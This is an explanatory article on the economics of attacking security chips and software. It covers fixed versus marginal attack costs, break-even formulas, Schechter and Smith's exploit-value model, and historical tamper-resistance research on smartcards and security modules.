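# Fixed and Marginal Attack Costs in Hardware Security

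## What fixed and marginal attack costs are

In hardware security, attacking a type of chip has a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once to find a way in and make it work, and a marginal cost, which the attacker pays for each further chip of the same design. The marginal cost is usually much lower. Manufacturing costs divide the same way, into the fixed cost of a factory and the small added cost of each product. Security researchers use the distinction to predict which attacks somebody will bother to develop and how many devices those attacks will then compromise.

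### What a security chip protects

A security chip is a small processor that must keep doing its job even when the person holding it wants it to do something else. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* lists common examples, including the chips in bank cards, phone SIMs, transport tickets, pay-TV cards and printer cartridges. Some protect a secret key, a long number that lets a bank or phone network check that a card is genuine. Others protect firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, or enforce a rule on use, such as which cartridges a printer will accept or which channels a viewer has paid for.

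Breaking such a chip means extracting the key or the firmware, or making the device act against its rule. Designers have two defences. Tamper resistance is a device's ability to protect its secrets and behaviour from an attacker who physically holds it. Tamper evidence means that an attack may succeed but leaves traces an inspector can find. Anderson attributes both to the military wish to make stolen keys worthless, either because a thief cannot extract them or because the theft would be obvious.

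AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run large models, are recent candidates for the same treatment. A governed AI chip is an accelerator with built-in functions that report on, limit or license its use, such as a computation meter, a location check, or an operating licence that lapses without renewal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that designers could adapt for metering. It is unclear whether current chips could keep a private key from somebody with physical access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking, but in mid-November 2026 it was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking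 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### The two costs and the two phases

The fixed cost, F, is what an attacker pays once to find a working attack and build the tools for it. It includes wages, the laboratory, and the sample chips ruined during the search. The marginal cost, c, is what the attacker pays to apply a known attack to one more device.

The value per device, v, is what one broken device is worth to the attacker, which can differ greatly from its retail price. For example, a forged TV card that opens every channel is worth whatever a viewer will pay for it, even though a blank plastic card is worth very little. The number of devices, n, is how many the attacker breaks with the same discovery.

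Laboratories that certify smartcards make a similar distinction between two phases of an attack. In the identification phase, an attacker finds an attack on a type of device and makes it work for the first time. In the exploitation phase, somebody applies the known attack to a particular device. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the rating manual of the European Union's certification scheme, the first phase ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. The manual assumes that a different person then carries out the attack. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) notes that this person may be a weaker attacker than the discoverer. ENISA notes in a footnote that full sharing of the script is a worst case, since rival criminal groups have little reason to share their findings.

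Identification corresponds roughly to fixed cost and exploitation to marginal cost, but this correspondence fails for equipment. Marc Witteman, of the Dutch security-testing firm Riscure, uses it in the slides of *When Hardware Attacks scale* (2019), labelling identification "fixed cost" and exploitation "variable cost".

ENISA scores an attack in points, with more points for a harder attack, and counts equipment in both identification and exploitation. A tool that costs more than €200,000 earns five points in identification and six in exploitation. This makes sense for an evaluator, because whoever follows the script needs the tool too. For the attacker, though, the price of a workshop for repeated attacks belongs in F, even if the workshop is used only for exploitation, because the attacker buys it once and uses it on every device.

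Equipment used in the exploitation phase can add to either fixed or marginal cost, depending on whether the attacker buys or rents it. Anderson puts the rent of a focused ion beam workstation, one of the most powerful tools for work on chips, at about $100 an hour. Suppose each device needs ten hours on such a machine. Renting then adds $1,000 to c, while buying a workstation for $200,000 adds that sum to F instead. Buying is cheaper if the attacker has more than 200 devices to attack.

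The exploitation score can also understate the marginal cost. If every device of a type holds the same master key and the attacker extracted it during identification, ENISA awards no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key. The marginal cost is low but rarely zero, because somebody still has to produce the forged cards and get them to customers.

### Witteman's formula and the break-even number

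In the slides of *When Hardware Attacks scale*, Witteman puts the attacker's business case into a single line:

profit = n(v − c) − F

Each broken device brings in v and costs c to break, so it contributes v − c towards the bill, and F comes off the total once. Setting the profit to zero and solving for n gives the break-even number, the number of devices at which an attack has repaid its fixed cost:

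break-even number = F / (v − c)

If c is at least as large as v, there is no break-even number, and attacking more devices leaves the loss unchanged or increases it. Otherwise, each device past the break-even number adds profit.

Witteman applies the formula to three cases. In the first, criminals fit stolen payment cards with extra hardware that intercepts the exchange with the shop's terminal, so they can pay without the PIN. In the second, they break into a retailer's network and steal customers' card details. In the third, pay-TV card sharing, one paid subscription supplies many viewers who have not paid. The profit figures are Witteman's, and the last two columns are derived from his inputs.

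| Case | F | c | v | n | Profit | Break-even number | Average cost per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment-card interception | €30,000 | €100 | €500 | 100 | €10,000 | 75 | €400 |
| Retail hack | €20,000 | €1 | €25 | 10,000 | €220,000 | about 833 | €3 |
| Pay-TV card sharing | €10,000 | €10 | €100 | 1,000,000 | about €90 million | about 111 | €10.01 |

The "devices" in the table are the replications Witteman counts. They are stolen cards in the first row, customers' card details in the second and viewers in the third, so not all of them are chips.

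On these figures, payment-card interception is only narrowly profitable. Each card leaves €400 after its own costs, so the first 75 cards cover the €30,000 and the whole profit comes from the last 25. If each card yielded €250 instead of €500, the break-even number would rise to 200 and the gang would lose €15,000. Card sharing, by contrast, breaks even at roughly 0.01% of its viewers and would still earn about €40 million if v were halved.

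These are round numbers for illustration, and real values can be far from them. Ferradi's *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* describes the forensic examination of a forged card from a payment-card fraud that French banks noticed in May 2011. The criminals used 40 modified cards for some 7,000 transactions, and the estimated net loss was below €600,000. That is up to €15,000 a card, thirty times Witteman's v, on fewer than half as many cards. With his F and c, the gang would have been in profit by the third card. The loss is an upper estimate and doesn't exactly match what the thieves earned, but even a fraction of it would make the weakest business in the table a good one. The formula is still usable, but its inputs need evidence in each case, and v can be as hard to guess as either cost.

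According to Witteman, n is limited by the number of potential victims, by detection and countermeasures, and by the effort of replicating the attack. He thinks this effort is low enough for a very large attack only where the exploitation runs in software.

### Average cost per device

The total bill for n devices is F + nc. Dividing by n gives the average cost per device:

average cost = F/n + c

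The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, while the second stays constant. In the payment-card case, a single card costs €30,100 to exploit. The average cost falls to €3,100 over ten cards, €400 over a hundred, €130 over a thousand and €103 over ten thousand. It never drops below €100, the marginal cost. At 75 cards it is exactly €500, which is v, so the break-even number is also the run length at which the average cost falls to the value of one device.

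The fixed cost matters most when an attack is repeated a few times, and the marginal cost when it is repeated many times. If a designer makes the payment-card attack ten times as expensive to find, the break-even number rises from 75 cards to 750, far more than the hundred available, and the attack is no longer profitable. In the card-sharing case, the same tenfold increase raises the average cost only from €10.01 to €10.10 per viewer, a negligible change. To make card sharing unprofitable at a million viewers, a defender would have to raise F to about €90 million or c to almost €100.

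Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same model for software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They multiply the profit per exploit, which already accounts for the marginal cost, by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. They use this to explain why criminals have mostly left obscure programs alone. An application with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so F/n is higher for the small program despite its weaker defences. They expect language models to change this by making weaknesses in little-used software much cheaper to find, which would lower F.

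The number of devices attacked can also determine which attack is cheaper. Suppose one attack on a chip has a fixed cost of €10,000 and a marginal cost of €500 per device, while another has a fixed cost of €100,000 and a marginal cost of €50. Their total costs are equal at 200 devices. The first attack is cheaper below that number, and the second is cheaper above it. An evaluator who looks only for the cheapest way to break a single sample will report the first attack and may never price the second.

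In *The Cost of Repetition*, Fruböse and Hetzel (2026) study such reversals in general, letting the cost of an attack be any increasing function of the number of times it is carried out. A fixed sum plus a constant c per repetition is one such function. Attackers may also learn with practice, so that each doubling of the number of repetitions cuts the cost of the next attempt to between 75 and 90 per cent of its previous level. At 80 per cent, by their formula, a hundred repetitions cost about 33 times as much as the first one, compared with a hundred times if c were constant. The cost per attempt can also rise, when attackers use up a scarce resource or have to coordinate a larger group. The break-even formula holds exactly only for a constant c, but it is a sensible place to start because estimates of F and c are seldom precise enough to show that c varies.

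### Why the value of one device misleads

An attack can be profitable even when the first successful break costs far more than one device is worth. In Witteman's cases, that break costs about 60 times the value of one device in payment-card interception, 800 times in the retail hack and 100 times in card sharing, yet all three attacks make money. The retail hack has the highest ratio, but it earns 22 times as much as payment-card interception. A manufacturer may reason that nobody will spend €10,000 on an attack when each card protects a €100 subscription, but the same reasoning would rule out all three of these attacks.

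The error is counting all of F against one device when many devices share a design. Security engineers call a vulnerability that defeats every system of a type at once a class break (Schneier, 2016, *Class Breaks*). It is better to compare F with n(v − c), the most that the whole run can contribute toward F. Once the attack exists, comparing c with v shows whether attacking another device is worthwhile.

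How far a break spreads depends heavily on where the designer put the secrets. Anderson notes that pay-TV cards often share a universal key, so one compromise lets an attacker make large numbers of counterfeits, while breaking a bank card opens only one account. Individual keys keep the marginal cost c high, but they do not make the one-device comparison valid again. What the attacker learned about the design still applies to the next card, so opening a second account costs c, not F + c.

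The single device is the right unit for measuring attack cost when only one device is worth attacking, or when breaking a chip is worth almost nothing to the person holding it. Anderson gives the SIM card as an example of the second case, since a subscriber who hacked his own SIM could only charge calls to his own account.

A large fixed cost may not deter forgers who can spread it over many cards. In 1986, when Anderson worked as a banker, a smartcard vendor told him that the product had to be secure because the machinery for making the cards cost $20 million, but he did not believe it. If forgers had needed to buy that machinery themselves, a run of a million cards would have brought its cost down to $20 a card.

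For a criminal business, v is revenue. Carlini and colleagues restrict their model to attackers of that kind. A government that wants unlicensed AI chips may place a value on each one that the market price doesn't reflect, and it may accept a financial loss. The arithmetic still applies, but v is then what the government would give up to have one more working chip.

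## What the first tamper-resistance papers found about cost

Much of the early evidence on what it costs to break a security chip comes from three papers published between 1996 and 1999, all co-written by the computer scientist Markus Kuhn. They report working times, sample counts and equipment prices, which we can sort into fixed cost (F) and marginal cost (c), although the papers don't use those terms. The first two also use IBM's classification of attackers.

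### IBM's three classes of attacker

In 1991 D. G. Abraham and three co-authors described a range of IBM security products in the *IBM Systems Journal* and divided potential attackers into three classes:

- **Class I, clever outsiders,** are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. Their equipment may be only moderately sophisticated, and they tend to exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
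- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders,** have specialised technical training and experience. They understand parts of the system, could gain access to most of it, and often have highly sophisticated tools.
- **Class III, funded organisations,** can assemble teams of specialists with great financial backing. They can analyse a system in depth, design sophisticated attacks and use the most advanced tools, and they may employ Class II attackers.

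The classes rank attackers by skill and means but don't include attack costs, so a designer who wants to stop Class II attackers can't tell whether an attack must cost $10,000 or $1 million. *Tamper resistance and hardware security*, a 2009 set of lecture slides from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, gives rough attack times for grades of protection, from hours or days for the weakest microcontrollers to days or weeks for those that resist many low-cost attacks. It gives a single range for each grade, with no separate figures for first and repeat attacks.

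*Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note*, a 1996 paper by Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, quotes IBM's classes of attackers but treats access to the device as the critical question. A service engineer could disable the protection of a bank's security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules in a watched computer room and controlled service visits. But a pay-TV subscriber has the card at home, unobserved, and can get more cards. The paper therefore assumes that every attacker can obtain several samples to experiment on.

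### Three months and $300

The paper's main case is the DS5002FP, a microcontroller from Dallas Semiconductor found in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. It stored its software in external memory, encrypted under a key unique to each chip. A European signals security agency had described the product family as the most secure processors on general sale.

Kuhn broke the chip in a student laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. He used an ordinary PC, a circuit with less than $100 of parts, and a test clip that cost around $200. He designed the attack and got it working in less than three months. The attack recovered all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and opened a code lock that Germany's federal information security agency had set as a challenge. The paper classifies this as a Class I attack.

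The $300 is only a small part of F because it leaves out Kuhn's time. If three months of a skilled engineer's work cost $15,000, F would be about $15,300, and an attacker who cleared $100 on each device would break even at 153 devices. If Kuhn had failed to find the weakness, he would have spent the same three months for no return. The Class I label fits his budget and equipment well enough, but it doesn't indicate how many people could have done the work.

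Since every chip had its own key, an attacker had to repeat part of the work on each one. The paper gives no time per device, but judging by its other figures, each one probably took minutes. The equipment could make more than 300 trials a second, so the first search, which covered 65,536 combinations, would take less than four minutes. Later searches were much shorter. Each additional chip therefore took very little time compared with the three months of research.

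The case also shows that an expensive defence may add little to F. Dallas sold a version of the chip with an extra metal layer to stop attackers from probing the circuit, and its manual warned that any attempt to remove the layer would destroy the key or the security lock. Kuhn's attack did not exploit a physical weakness or a flaw in the encryption algorithms. The cost to break a system is the least an attacker must spend to find and use a way in, so strengthening one route does not raise that cost while a cheaper route stays open.

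### Expensive laboratories, cheap access

The 1996 paper also reports that a Cambridge team reverse engineered Intel's 80386, an ordinary PC processor, in two weeks. The team usually needed about six samples of a chip to get its layout right. These figures don't cover a complete attack, because learning a chip's layout is only a step towards extracting a key. They also leave out the earlier work of developing the imaging method and software, which the team could reuse on other designs. An attacker may therefore not have to repeat some of the work when breaking a second design.

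Attackers could use expensive equipment without buying it, which lowered what looked like the main barrier to an attack. According to the *Cautionary Note*, a focused ion beam workstation cost several million dollars, but low-budget attackers could rent time on one from semiconductor companies. It also reported several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories worldwide, some in universities, where students sometimes got to use the machines. Three years later, *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) put the price of a modern ion beam workstation at less than half a million dollars and the rent at a few hundred dollars an hour. A complete workstation for probing chips cost tens of thousands of dollars new, but a patient buyer could assemble the necessary tools from second-hand parts for under $10,000.

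Anderson and Kuhn (1997), in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, proposed measuring a product's tamper resistance by the time and money its defences force an attacker to spend. They remarked that researchers, evaluators and engineers had given too little attention to estimating either. An attack could cost much less than a state-of-the-art semiconductor laboratory, which cost millions of dollars. Undergraduates could use some of the necessary instruments unsupervised, and other attackers could buy them for a few thousand dollars at most. A smartcard manufacturer's development kit, which included full documentation and real cards for testing, cost a similar amount.

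New research can also lower the cost of an attack after a product is on sale. In October 1996, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir announced an attack on DES, a cipher then common in banking, that needed about 200 faulty results from the device. By April 1997, Anderson and Kuhn had a method that needed one to ten, using faults that hackers could already produce in real cards.

In another of their cases, an attacker would have needed no equipment. A bank had asked for a function in its security module to help change customers' account numbers. The manufacturer supplied it with a warning to remove it after a single use, but the bank left it in place. About a year later, one of the bank's programmers noticed that the function could reveal other customers' PINs, and reported the problem. For a thief in the same job, F would have been close to zero.

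The 1997 measure has its own weakness, because it describes "the attacker" as if there were only one break to pay for. A rating based only on the first break would make the DS5002FP look much safer than it was for a pay-TV company with a million subscribers.

### Cost and delay

The *Cautionary Note* considers what might stop a Class III attacker by looking at nuclear weapons, which governments spend billions of dollars to secure. Designers of weapon controls assume that a hostile government would sacrifice some stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to obtain one that works. Such an attacker has a huge budget for samples and needs only one success, so a high F is a weak deterrent. The designers therefore include mechanisms that wreck the weapon and destroy its codes. Armed forces still guard the weapons and the control devices, and staff face surprise inspections.

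"Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" describes the only packages its authors knew of that were designed to withstand a Class III opponent with unsupervised access. These were built for treaty verification. To monitor a nuclear test ban, engineers put seismic sensors in a steel tube, lowered it into a borehole and filled the hole with concrete. The seismometers could detect tampering with fairly high probability, and inspectors made random visits as a further check. The packages only had to reveal tampering, which is easier than keeping a secret. The paper concludes that massive construction and surprise inspections can be enough to detect tampering, but that preventing the loss of a key with near certainty requires explosives and guards.

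Anderson and Kuhn inferred that military agencies had limited confidence in tamper-resistant devices, especially portable ones, against a Class III opponent with unsupervised access. After reading a draft of their paper, a senior agency official confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". A senior scientist at a leading chipmaker held a similar view. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and they don't establish how much cost or delay a designer can impose.

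Some devices cost a great deal to attack. The IBM 4758, a security module for banks, erased its keys when its sensors detected an intrusion. Anderson (2001), in *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, reported that his team had questioned its designer for a day and examined partly dismantled units, but still had no practical plan that would give a client better than even odds of extracting the keys within a year for $1 million. This puts F far above the cost of the Dallas attack, though it does not refute the official, since Anderson did not call the attack impossible. Such a module sold for perhaps $2,000, but the key inside might generate the PINs of eleven million customers, so one device could be worth a very expensive attack.

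A smartcard cannot easily erase its secrets in response to tampering. Kömmerling and Kuhn point out that this defence requires continuous power, and a card the size of a credit card had no room for the battery. They saw no really effective short-term protection for smartcards against carefully planned attacks with an ion beam.

The 1996 paper accepts that some devices will be compromised and advises engineers to make sure that the loss of "a moderate number of accessible devices" will not be disastrous for the system. Its example is the electronic wallet, a payment system in which shops' terminals often held secrets common to the whole network. The paper recommends that such systems be able to keep working after a compromise, with full reconciliation of accounts, intrusion detection and lists of blocked cards. These measures reduce v, because a stolen key earns less before the operator blocks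 it, and they limit n, but they do not change F or c.

### From weeks to seconds

Kömmerling and Kuhn come closest to the later economic models. They distinguish invasive attacks, where the attacker opens the chip's package and works directly on the circuit, from non-invasive ones, which leave the card physically unharmed. Invasive attacks with probes take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. Once someone has prepared a non-invasive attack for a particular processor and software version, it usually takes seconds to repeat on another card of the same type. The equipment is often cheap to copy and can pass for a normal card reader.

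Invasive attacks are slow, but they require little prior knowledge and use much the same techniques on many products. Most non-invasive attacks are fast but require detailed knowledge of the processor and its software. Attackers therefore often start by studying a few chips invasively, then use the results to develop a cheaper, faster non-invasive attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this happen "numerous times" in pay-TV piracy.

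The saving is large. If the invasive method takes one day per card and the non-invasive method takes ten seconds, a thousand cards would take nearly three years of laboratory time with the invasive method and less than three hours of a technician's time with the non-invasive one. Developing the faster method adds to F, so it is worthwhile only if there are many cards to attack.

The fast, non-invasive attack also leaves the card unharmed, so the owner may not notice that its keys were stolen, and the operator is unlikely to cancel them before the thief uses them. This secrecy makes the attack more valuable, so it can raise v in the profit formula as well as lower c.

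Kömmerling and Kuhn do not say how many pirate groups followed this pattern, how much they spent on preparation, or how many gave up. Their evidence comes from practitioners' experience in a single market. It shows that the first break can cost far more than later ones, but not how often attackers find a cheap way to repeat a break.

### What has held and what has dated

None of the three papers models when an attacker would invest; formal investment models did so later. Kuhn's three months of work show that one capable person could break the DS5002FP, but not that a criminal would have paid for the attempt without knowing whether it would work. The published costs also come almost entirely from successful attacks, because an attacker who spends a year on a chip and fails seldom writes a paper. Averages drawn from this literature will therefore underestimate F.

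The first break of a device still costs more than later ones. Anderson's 2020 textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* puts the cost of reconstructing a typical smartcard's circuit at about $30,000, after which cloning each further card of that type costs only as much as extracting its memory. The weakness behind the Dallas attack has also lasted. In 2017 Sergei Skorobogatov, a colleague of Anderson's at Cambridge, used a related method against a chip from the car industry. Anderson's team never found a way to attack the IBM 4758's hardware, although he and Mike Bond found flaws in the commands of its banking software that could leak PINs and keys.

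Anderson calls IBM's attacker classes "a bit dated" because Class I attackers now rent Class III equipment, and Class III includes commercial competitors and university teams as well as national laboratories. Renting had already blurred the distinction between the classes in 1996, so a designer should not infer an attacker's tools from the attacker's budget.

The prices and working times are no longer current. Most smartcard processors of 1999 had features 0.5 to 1 micrometre wide and two layers of metal wiring. By 2007 manufacturers used features of 0.13 to 0.18 micrometres and typically seven metal layers, which made targets harder to find and reach. Anderson recalls that attackers broke everything in the late 1990s, but that by 2007 a smartcard attack could take a year and cost more than $1 million, with no certainty of success. By 2019 better laboratory equipment was helping attackers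 catch up, and he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands.

Smartcards are also a poor guide to the cost of attacking a large processor, because a designer can hide the security logic among billions of other transistors. Sony did this with the PlayStation 2 in 2000, building a check for licensed accessories into the console's graphics chip. According to Anderson, rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up.

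## When finding a break is worth its price

The profit formula n(v − c) − F depends on the number of devices attacked, n, which nobody knows before the search starts. The manufacturer may notice the attack and close the hole after three devices or after three hundred. An attacker deciding whether to pay F therefore has to estimate how long the break will last.

Schechter and Smith (2003) built that estimate into a model of theft through computer networks in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* The thief is an outsider who looks for an unreported flaw in a packaged system, a product that many organisations install in the same form. The thief pays once to find the flaw and compares that cost with the expected gains from every organisation that uses the product. The model gives the cost to break at which theft stops being profitable. Schechter had already proposed cost to break as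 a measure of commercial software's security in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002).

Schechter and Smith distinguish serial thieves, who rob victims carefully and one at a time, from parallel thieves, who automate the attack to rob many victims at once.

### One victim after another

Each attack by a serial thief succeeds with probability Ps and then yields v. With probability Pc, the thief is caught and convicted and loses K, the money value of the fine, the prison term and any confiscated loot. (Schechter and Smith call this loss F, but here F is the fixed cost.) With probability Pd, the attack leads someone to find and fix the flaw, which makes the exploit, the thief's method of attack, useless. Schechter and Smith assume that a conviction always reveals the method, so Pc cannot be larger than Pd.

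The average gain from one attack is Ps·v − Pc·K. A second attack is possible only if the exploit survived the first, which has probability 1 − Pd, and a third only if it survived twice, which has probability (1 − Pd)². With an endless supply of identical victims, the exploit is worth

value = (Ps·v − Pc·K) × [1 + (1 − Pd) + (1 − Pd)² + …]

The bracket is a geometric series that adds up to 1/Pd, so

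value = (Ps·v − Pc·K) / Pd

The term 1/Pd, which serves as n in the profit formula, is the average number of attacks the thief can make, including the one that exposes the flaw. If Pd is 1%, the average is 100 attacks.

Schechter and Smith include no cost for carrying out each attack. That is reasonable for much software, but it leaves out laboratory work on individual chips. An extension of their formula subtracts the marginal cost, which the attacker pays whether or not the attack succeeds:

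value = (Ps·v − Pc·K − c) / Pd

The attacker should invest if this value is greater than F.

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time, a broken device is worth $10,000, and each attack costs $1,000. The chance of conviction is 0.5% and the penalty is equivalent to $100,000, so the expected penalty is $500. Each attack then earns a net average of $9,000 − $500 − $1,000 = $7,500. If Pd is 1%, the exploit is worth $750,000, and an attacker who expects to spend $500,000 on finding it should go ahead. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

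| Change | Average profit per attack | Pd | Value of the exploit | Worth an F of $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,500 | 1% | $750,000 | Yes |
| Chance of exposure doubles | $7,500 | 2% | $375,000 | No |
| Success rate halves | $3,000 | 1% | $300,000 | No |
| Marginal cost doubles | $6,500 | 1% | $650,000 | Yes |
| Penalty doubles | $7,000 | 1% | $700,000 | Yes |

Doubling Pd always halves the value of the exploit, even if the defender can neither stop the attacks nor catch the thief. In the example, the attacker's decision changes once Pd reaches 1.5%. To get the same result by making each attack more expensive, a designer would have to raise c from $1,000 to $3,500.

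Schechter and Smith suggest several ways to raise Pd. For example, monitoring firms can publish new attacks immediately, and defenders can build honeynets, which are decoy networks for thieves to break into. Schechter and Smith are less confident about off-the-shelf detection tools, because a thief can buy the same tool and adjust the exploit until the tool misses it. Customised tools avoid this problem but cost more.

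The value of an exploit is an average, and any one investment can turn out very differently. At $7,500 an attack, the attacker needs 67 attacks to recover $500,000. With a Pd of 1%, the exploit has about a 52% chance of lasting that long, so nearly half of these investments would lose money even though the average one makes $250,000. With a Pd of 2%, the chance of lasting that long is about 26%.

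Software attackers seem to limit their fixed costs. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) report in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attacks on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They attribute this to the high initial cost of building an exploit, which gives attackers a reason to reuse one that still works. The pattern fits the investment rule, although some of the unused vulnerabilities may have been worthless.

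In Schechter and Smith's model, an exploit can lose its value only through use. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) also allow for the chance that it stops working while its owner waits to use it. They find that when every use is worth the same, as it roughly is for thieves of credit-card data, the owner should start at once and continue for as long as possible, so ignoring the option to wait makes little difference for this kind of thief. They also discount later gains, typically by 10% a year. At one attack a week, that discount would reduce the value of the $750,000 exploit to about $625,000.

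### The debt to Becker

Schechter and Smith credit the economist Gary Becker with the foundation of their model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U(Y) the utility that the offender gets from an income of Y. For offenders who are indifferent to risk and care only about the average, this comes down to Y − p·f. If the income is Ps·v, the probability Pc and the punishment K, the result is Schechter and Smith's average gain from one attack.

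Their main addition is a reusable exploit. Becker's offender can judge each offence separately, but a thief who needs an exploit has to pay for it before the first theft and rely on later thefts to recover the money. Becker also compares crime with other uses of the offender's time, which is a reason to count unpaid work, such as Kuhn's three months on the Dallas chip, in F.

Becker also examined whether raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity, as people with judicial experience commonly believed. In his model, a given percentage increase in either has the same effect on an offender who is indifferent to risk, so a stronger response to probability implies that offenders like risk. He cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States that usually showed this stronger response.

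Schechter and Smith's model gives another reason for it, which does not depend on a taste for risk. Convicting a thief also exposes the exploit. Suppose the police double Pc from 0.5% to 1%, and the extra convictions reveal flaws that would otherwise have stayed secret, raising Pd from 1% to 1.5%. The value of the exploit falls from $750,000 to about $467,000, less than the fixed cost. Doubling the penalty instead lowers it only to $700,000.

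Penalties may also be very small in practice. Schechter and Smith cited Massachusetts, where the maximum penalty for breaking into a computer system was then a $1,000 fine and 30 days in prison. They thought the harder problem was thieves in foreign jurisdictions, for whom K might be zero.

### Small stocks and unequal victims

The endless series of victims is a poor description of a product that exists in small numbers. If there are only n devices, the series stops after n terms, and the exploit is worth

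value = (Ps·v − Pc·K − c) × [1 − (1 − Pd)ⁿ] / Pd

With 50 devices and a Pd of 1%, the value is about $296,000 instead of $750,000. Even if nobody ever detected the attack, 50 devices at $7,500 each would bring in only $375,000, so an attacker facing an F of $500,000 would stay away. Better detection also reduces the value less than it does with a large stock. Doubling Pd to 2% lowers the value to about $238,000, a fall of one-fifth rather than one-half, because the attacker often runs out of devices before anyone discovers the flaw.

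The risk of exposure also raises the break-even number. Without it, the attacker would need 67 devices to recover the $500,000 fixed cost. If each attack has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, the attacker needs a stock of 110 devices for the expected gains to cover that cost. At 2%, no stock is large enough, because the expected gains can never exceed $375,000.

Schechter and Smith also let victims differ in the loot they offer and the risks they pose. The thief's expected income is then the sum of the gains from each victim, each multiplied by the probability that the exploit still works when the thief reaches that victim. The thief continues as long as the next attack has a positive expected gain.

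The order matters because an early victim may expose the flaw and prevent the later attacks. If the risks do not depend on the order, the attacker should rank victims by average profit divided by chance of exposure, highest first. For example, a careless company might be worth $7,500 with a 1% chance of exposure, and a watchful one $20,000 with a 10% chance. Robbing the careless company first brings an expected $27,300 from the pair, compared with $26,750 in the opposite order. The watchful company is more likely to escape, since the series may end before its turn.

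This gives organisations a selfish reason to share what they learn about attacks, as Schechter and Smith recommend. A victim known for passing on evidence is a less attractive target, even if the evidence mainly protects others. They cite research that found burglars were less likely to rob homes that showed signs of reporting crimes.

A long series of thefts also gives the thief more to lose, because K includes any loot the authorities confiscate. In the example, with a 0.5% chance of conviction per attack, another attack stops being worthwhile once the thief could lose $1.5 million on top of the original penalty. At an average of $9,000 per attack, that happens after about 167 attacks. Treating K as constant therefore overstates the value of a very long series if the thief keeps the loot where the police can find it.

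### Many victims at once

Parallel thieves strike too quickly for a patch to reach the remaining targets in time, so Pd drops out of the calculation. They risk losing everything at once if the police trace the attack or the victims secure their machines before the thieves have collected the loot. Schechter and Smith assume that each additional target raises the probability of this total loss by a small amount, r.

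If every target holds loot worth v and r is the same for all of them, an attack on n targets has an expected return of

n·v·(1 − n·r)

One more target adds to the loot but reduces the chance of keeping any of it. The two effects balance at approximately

best n = 1 / (2r)

If r is 0.001, the best attack covers 500 targets. The thieves then have an even chance of losing everything, and at $10,000 a target their expected return is $2.5 million.

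Schechter and Smith leave out the marginal cost here too. If the thieves pay c for every target, including when they later lose the loot, the expected profit before fixed cost is n·v·(1 − n·r) − n·c. The best number becomes

best n = (1 − c/v) / (2r)

and the profit at that number is (v − c)² / (4·r·v). The thieves should invest if this profit exceeds F. If c is 20% of v, they attack 400 targets instead of 500, and the expected profit falls from $2.5 million to $1.6 million. A marginal cost of one-fifth of the loot thus removes more than one-third of the profit. The fixed cost affects whether the attack happens but not its size, because the thieves have already paid it by the time they choose n.

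The factor of one-half in these formulas depends on how the risks combine. Schechter and Smith add them, so with r at 0.001 the thieves would be certain to fail if they attacked 1,000 targets. If each target carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of keeping the loot would fall more slowly, and without a marginal cost the best attack would cover about 1,000 targets. The formulas therefore predict the direction of change better than the exact number of victims.

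Defenders can raise r by using varied defences. When many organisations use the same packaged defence, a thief who gets past it once takes very little extra risk at the next. Shared defences could also leave insurers with claims from many customers at once. For hardware, the parallel model applies mainly to attacks that run in software, because attacks that require work on each device are too slow to finish before the defender responds.

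### Flaws that nobody can patch

Pd is the chance that somebody notices an attack and then closes the hole. The model assumes both happen before the next theft. Schechter and Smith acknowledged that real users were slower, and cited a serious flaw in the Apache web server that many had still not fixed after a virus began to exploit it.

Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that patching 90% of vulnerable systems may take more than six months. They also found, in up to three years of attack records from more than a million computers, that for about 800 days after an attack, a computer was more likely to face the same exploit again than a new exploit. Even for software, an exploit usually loses value gradually after it is discovered.

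Software makers may be getting faster at producing fixes. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines zero-days as vulnerabilities without a public fix. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) found an average zero-day window of 34.2 days and a median of nine. An older study found an average lifespan of about 320 days, though differences in the data could explain part of the gap. The two largest datasets contain only software flaws, so these figures are weak evidence about chips.

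Firmware updates can work around some hardware flaws, but a flaw in a chip's permanent circuitry or factory-fixed code may remain for the life of the device. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of being noticed. If the manufacturer can always block the exploit once it notices an attack, Pd is 10% and the exploit in the example is worth $75,000. If it can do so in only one case out of ten, Pd is 1% and the exploit is worth $750,000. If no remedy exists, Pd is zero and the exploit is worth $7,500 times the total number of devices, so 67 devices are enough to justify an F of $500,000.

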